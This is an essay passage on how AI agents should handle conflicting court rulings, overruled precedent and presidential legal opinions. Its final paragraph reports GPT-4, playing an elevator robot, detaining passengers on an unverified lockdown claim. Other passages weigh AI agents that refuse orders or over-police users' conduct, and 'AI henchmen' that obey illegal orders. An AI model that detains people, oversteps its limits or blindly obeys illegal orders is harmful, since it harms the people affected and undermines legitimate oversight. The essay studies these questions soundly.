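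Disagreement between appeals courts can last for years. In 2017 the court that covers Indiana held that Title VII protects gay workers, while the one that covers Georgia held that it does not. Until the Supreme Court settled the question in Bostock in 2020, a company with offices in Indianapolis and Atlanta had different federal duties in each. A personnel system could have followed the local court in each city. It could also have applied the stricter rule in both, since no law required the company to fire anyone for being gay.

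An AI system cannot simply follow the stricter rule when courts impose opposite duties. On April 7, 2023, a federal judge in Texas suspended the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone but delayed the order's effect for a week. The same day, a judge in Washington State ordered the agency not to reduce access to the drug in 17 states and the District of Columbia. An AI system at the FDA could not have resolved the conflict by doing nothing, because the Texas suspension would have taken effect anyway. It would have needed to pass the conflict to the agency's lawyers, who took it to higher courts. The Supreme Court put the Texas order on hold two weeks later.

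Caputo's comparison between precedent and training data is weaker for overruled precedents. A court can end a precedent's authority with one opinion, but one new document barely changes what a model has learned from thousands of older ones. A model trained in early 2024 would have learned from 40 years of decisions applying Chevron, which the Supreme Court overruled that June. If the model had drafted a brief that August without looking anything up, it might well have argued that a judge should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation.

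Kolt and colleagues suggest letting AI systems consult regularly updated databases of law. This would help here more than any scheme for weighing sources, but the database would have to record more than whether a case is still good law. Loper Bright left earlier rulings made under Chevron in place, so a warning next to every decision that cited Chevron would mislead the system into doubting rulings that still stand.

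### When the president's reading controls

Trump's 2025 order binds federal agency employees to the president's and attorney general's legal opinions. An AI agent at an agency is not an employee, so its designers must first decide how the order applies to it. O'Keefe's comparison with a human official in the same job is a reasonable start, because people already know roughly what such an official may do.

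If the statute is open to several readings and no court has ruled, the official should generally follow the president's reading. Slaughter strengthened the constitutional case for this by making agency heads easier to remove. But a court judgment against the government binds officials whatever the attorney general thinks. After the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs, the president could not have authorised a customs agent, human or artificial, to keep collecting the tariffs under the emergency powers law.

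The hardest case arises when the statute seems clear, no court has ruled, and the president reads it differently. As Hernandez Delgado recounts, O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen" that obey their principals even when the orders are illegal. A human official who doubts an order can ask for it in writing, alert an inspector general or resign. A government that replaces such officials with obedient software loses that check on its power. But software that rejected the president's reading whenever its own reading differed would be exercising power that voters gave to someone else.

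A reasonable compromise is for the agent to refuse an order that no competent lawyer could defend. If the order is only doubtful, the agent could take the steps that officials can later undo, record its objection and ask a human lawyer to review the rest. Mowshowitz reports that, under OpenAI's 2026 Spec, models should similarly flag disagreements with decisions and support human oversight.

### Choosing laws and resisting them

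Putting statutes first, or scoring laws by the degree of consent behind them, would let an AI system or its developer pick which laws count. A person who ignores a regulation affects a limited number of people and risks a penalty, but a developer that discounts regulations in a popular model could weaken them for millions of users, most of whom might never know. The 2026 Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model that privately decides what society should choose is "substituting its own judgment". That is a strong reason not to use democratic credentials to decide which valid laws to obey.

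The philosopher Seth Lazar, one of Kolt's co-authors, points to the value of being able to resist law, which strict obedience could destroy. People can break a rule they think unjust, accept the consequences and make others reconsider it. Software that makes disobedience impossible removes that option, even when the rule is bad.

In Poe v. Ullman (1961), the Supreme Court refused to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because the state hardly ever enforced it. That November, Estelle Griswold and a doctor, Lee Buxton, opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. The police arrested them and closed the clinic, a court fined each of them $100, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to married couples. They got a ruling only because they had broken the law. If AI systems had run the clinic's bookings, payments and supplies and had refused to help with anything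 illegal, the clinic might never have opened.

Lazar's point supports leaving people room to resist more than it supports letting AI systems choose which laws to break. Griswold acted openly and risked jail, and an AI system cannot answer for its choices in the same way. A system that refused to run her clinic could still have explained the ban, helped her lawyers prepare their case, and refrained from reporting her. This does not fully meet the objection, because if a society relied on such systems for most work, disobedience would still be harder than it was in 1961. Developers could reduce the problem by not making every system check its users' conduct. For example, a word processor does not need to check whether a leaflet advertises an illegal clinic.

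For an AI system, enforcing the law against people is more dangerous than refusing to help them break it. In one reported conversation, GPT-4 played a robot that operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A passenger told it that the government had ordered everyone to stay indoors because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in and released them only after some time. It had not checked whether the order existed, who had issued it or whether it allowed anyone to detain people. It could have told the couple what it had heard and taken them to the lobby.
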